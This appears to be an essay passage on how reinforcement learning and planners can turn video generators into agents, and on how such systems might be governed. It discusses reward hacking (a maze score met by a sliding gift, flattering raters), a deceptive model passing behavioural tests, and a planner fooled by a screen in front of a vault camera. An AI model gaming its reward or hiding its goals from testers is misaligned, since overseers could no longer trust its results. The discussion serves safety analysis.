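In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The argument from fixed recordings no longer applies, so it matters what the score measures. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues rewarded their version of Wan2.2 for videos that solved mazes and other puzzles without breaking the rules. *PhysRVG*, also from 2026, rewarded a generator for showing rigid bodies moving accurately. Both rewards depended on what a clip showed, not on what happened because someone watched it or acted on it.

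Engineers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Hubinger and colleagues draw on a result by Korbak and others, who proved that training with this penalty amounts to a Bayesian update. If the original generator gives a video $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and its reward is $r(v)$, the ideal result of training is

$$q(v)\propto p(v)\,e^{r(v)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. For example, if 20% of a generator's clips solve a maze and each solution earns a reward of 1, the share rises to 65% with $\lambda=0.5$ and to 97% with $\lambda=0.2$. The trained model is still a predictor in a sense, but it now behaves as if every prompt asked for a solution.

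Such training therefore has the same weakness as asking for a video of success. In the example of the two routes to town, a generator rewarded for every video that ends in arrival would still usually show the risky route. A robot rewarded only for actually arriving would learn to prefer the safe route, as long as the penalty was weak enough. The generator can earn its reward by showing lucky trips, but the robot can't control its luck, so training can improve only its choices. This is why rewarding real results does much more to turn a video model into an agent.

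A video generator can affect the real world through the people who watch its videos. A company that rewarded a generator for how long people kept watching would be training it to influence viewers, even if its only output was video.

The reward may also teach something that engineers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for pictures containing a cat is fairly clear, but a reward for pictures that people find beautiful is not. The model could learn what is beautiful, what those particular raters like, or how to flatter them. A maze score that measured only the distance between the elf and the gift would give full marks to a video in which the gift slides towards the elf.

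Hubinger and colleagues consider it an open question whether a fine-tuned model remains a predictor or becomes an agent. They think it plausible that the result is usually a predictor that behaves as if given a particular prompt. But they also describe how training could produce an agent. The model might at first do well by predicting a helpful person. Training could then discard most of what it knows about that person and keep only the part that works out how to reach a goal. Mixing ordinary prediction back into the training should make this less likely, because the model would still need the rest of that knowledge.

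### Is there any sign of it?

There is no direct evidence that any video generator pursues a goal of its own. A generator that settles early on a route through a maze could be doing so out of habit, and a robot that imitates successful people only copies the results of their planning.

Existing tests for goals wouldn't help much either. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a model whether it wants money, or what it would do if people wanted to shut it down. Genie 4 could answer through one of its characters, but the answer would be evidence about the character rather than the model. Another of their tests suits video better. The tester tells the model that people will try to carry out whatever it predicts, then asks what experiment they will do next and how it will turn out. The tester checks whether the model tends to predict simple experiments, then repeats the question, this time saying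 that people will ignore the answer. But a video generator's answers might differ only because the first prompt resembles the caption of an instructional video.

They also note that someone can prompt a predictor to behave like an agent, and that a deceptive model could pass any behavioural test. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the network. Researchers would need to find a representation of what happens after the video leaves the program, and show by experiment that changing this representation changes the video.

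### How short is the step from simulator to agent?

People can give a simulator an objective without waiting for it to develop one, and adding one is often technically simple. The cross-entropy method takes only a few dozen lines of code, and Cosmos Policy kept the design of the video generator it came from. It takes more work to collect recordings of robot actions and to make the predictions reliable enough, and many of these systems still fail on reliability.

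Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers should stop before letting an AI carry out its plans. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* contrasts agents with tools such as Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A very capable AI could work the same way, so people could inspect its advice before acting on it. Google DeepMind's use of Veo to evaluate robot policies fits this description, since engineers read the results and decide what to do.

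The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. Waiting for a person's approval is slow and expensive, so users have an incentive to remove it. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose what to compute and which data to collect. Robotics research supports both points. DreamZero generates new movements about seven times a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Kim and colleagues' planner benefited most from extra clips of actions that were rare in its model's training data. People selected those clips, but an agent that could identify where its predictions were weak could select its own. Gwern predicts that people will turn tools into agents, as they already do with video models. His argument doesn't require the tools to want anything, despite the title.

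A planner can also do harm with an accurate and entirely passive simulator if its objective depends on the predicted picture rather than the actual state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Christiano and others, in which a model predicts what a camera in a vault will show. The camera shows the diamond in place if it is safe, but also if a thief has taken it and put a screen displaying its image in front of the lens. A planner that selects actions by the predicted picture would rate both futures the same. Finn and Levine's robot made a harmless mistake of this kind when it moved its arm to the goal position instead of moving the object there.

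In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview about a policy brief, Fei-Fei Li argues that renderers, simulators and planners need different rules. A renderer can draw an attractive hospital wing without showing whether the building would stand up. Engineers may use a simulator to test a bridge in high wind, so its physics has to be right. A planner decides what a vehicle or a rescue robot does. Russell Wald, a co-author of the brief, adds that evaluation should be stricter the closer a system gets to physical action or decisions that affect safety.

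Wald's principle works best if the rules apply to uses rather than models. Cosmos 3 can do all three jobs, and a customer can add a search program to a simulator that a regulator has already approved. The developer's label would then no longer describe what the system does.

Simulators also need their own rules, even when no AI system has a dangerous goal. Amy Zegart, another co-author, describes a car that learns to drive in a simulated city where wet roads are less slippery than real ones. It learns to drive too fast in the rain, and it passes its safety test because the test uses the same simulator. According to Stanford HAI, no existing benchmark is adequate for regulators to approve a world model where safety is critical. Until one is, Li wants rigorous field tests, which for Zegart's car would mean driving on real roads in the rain.
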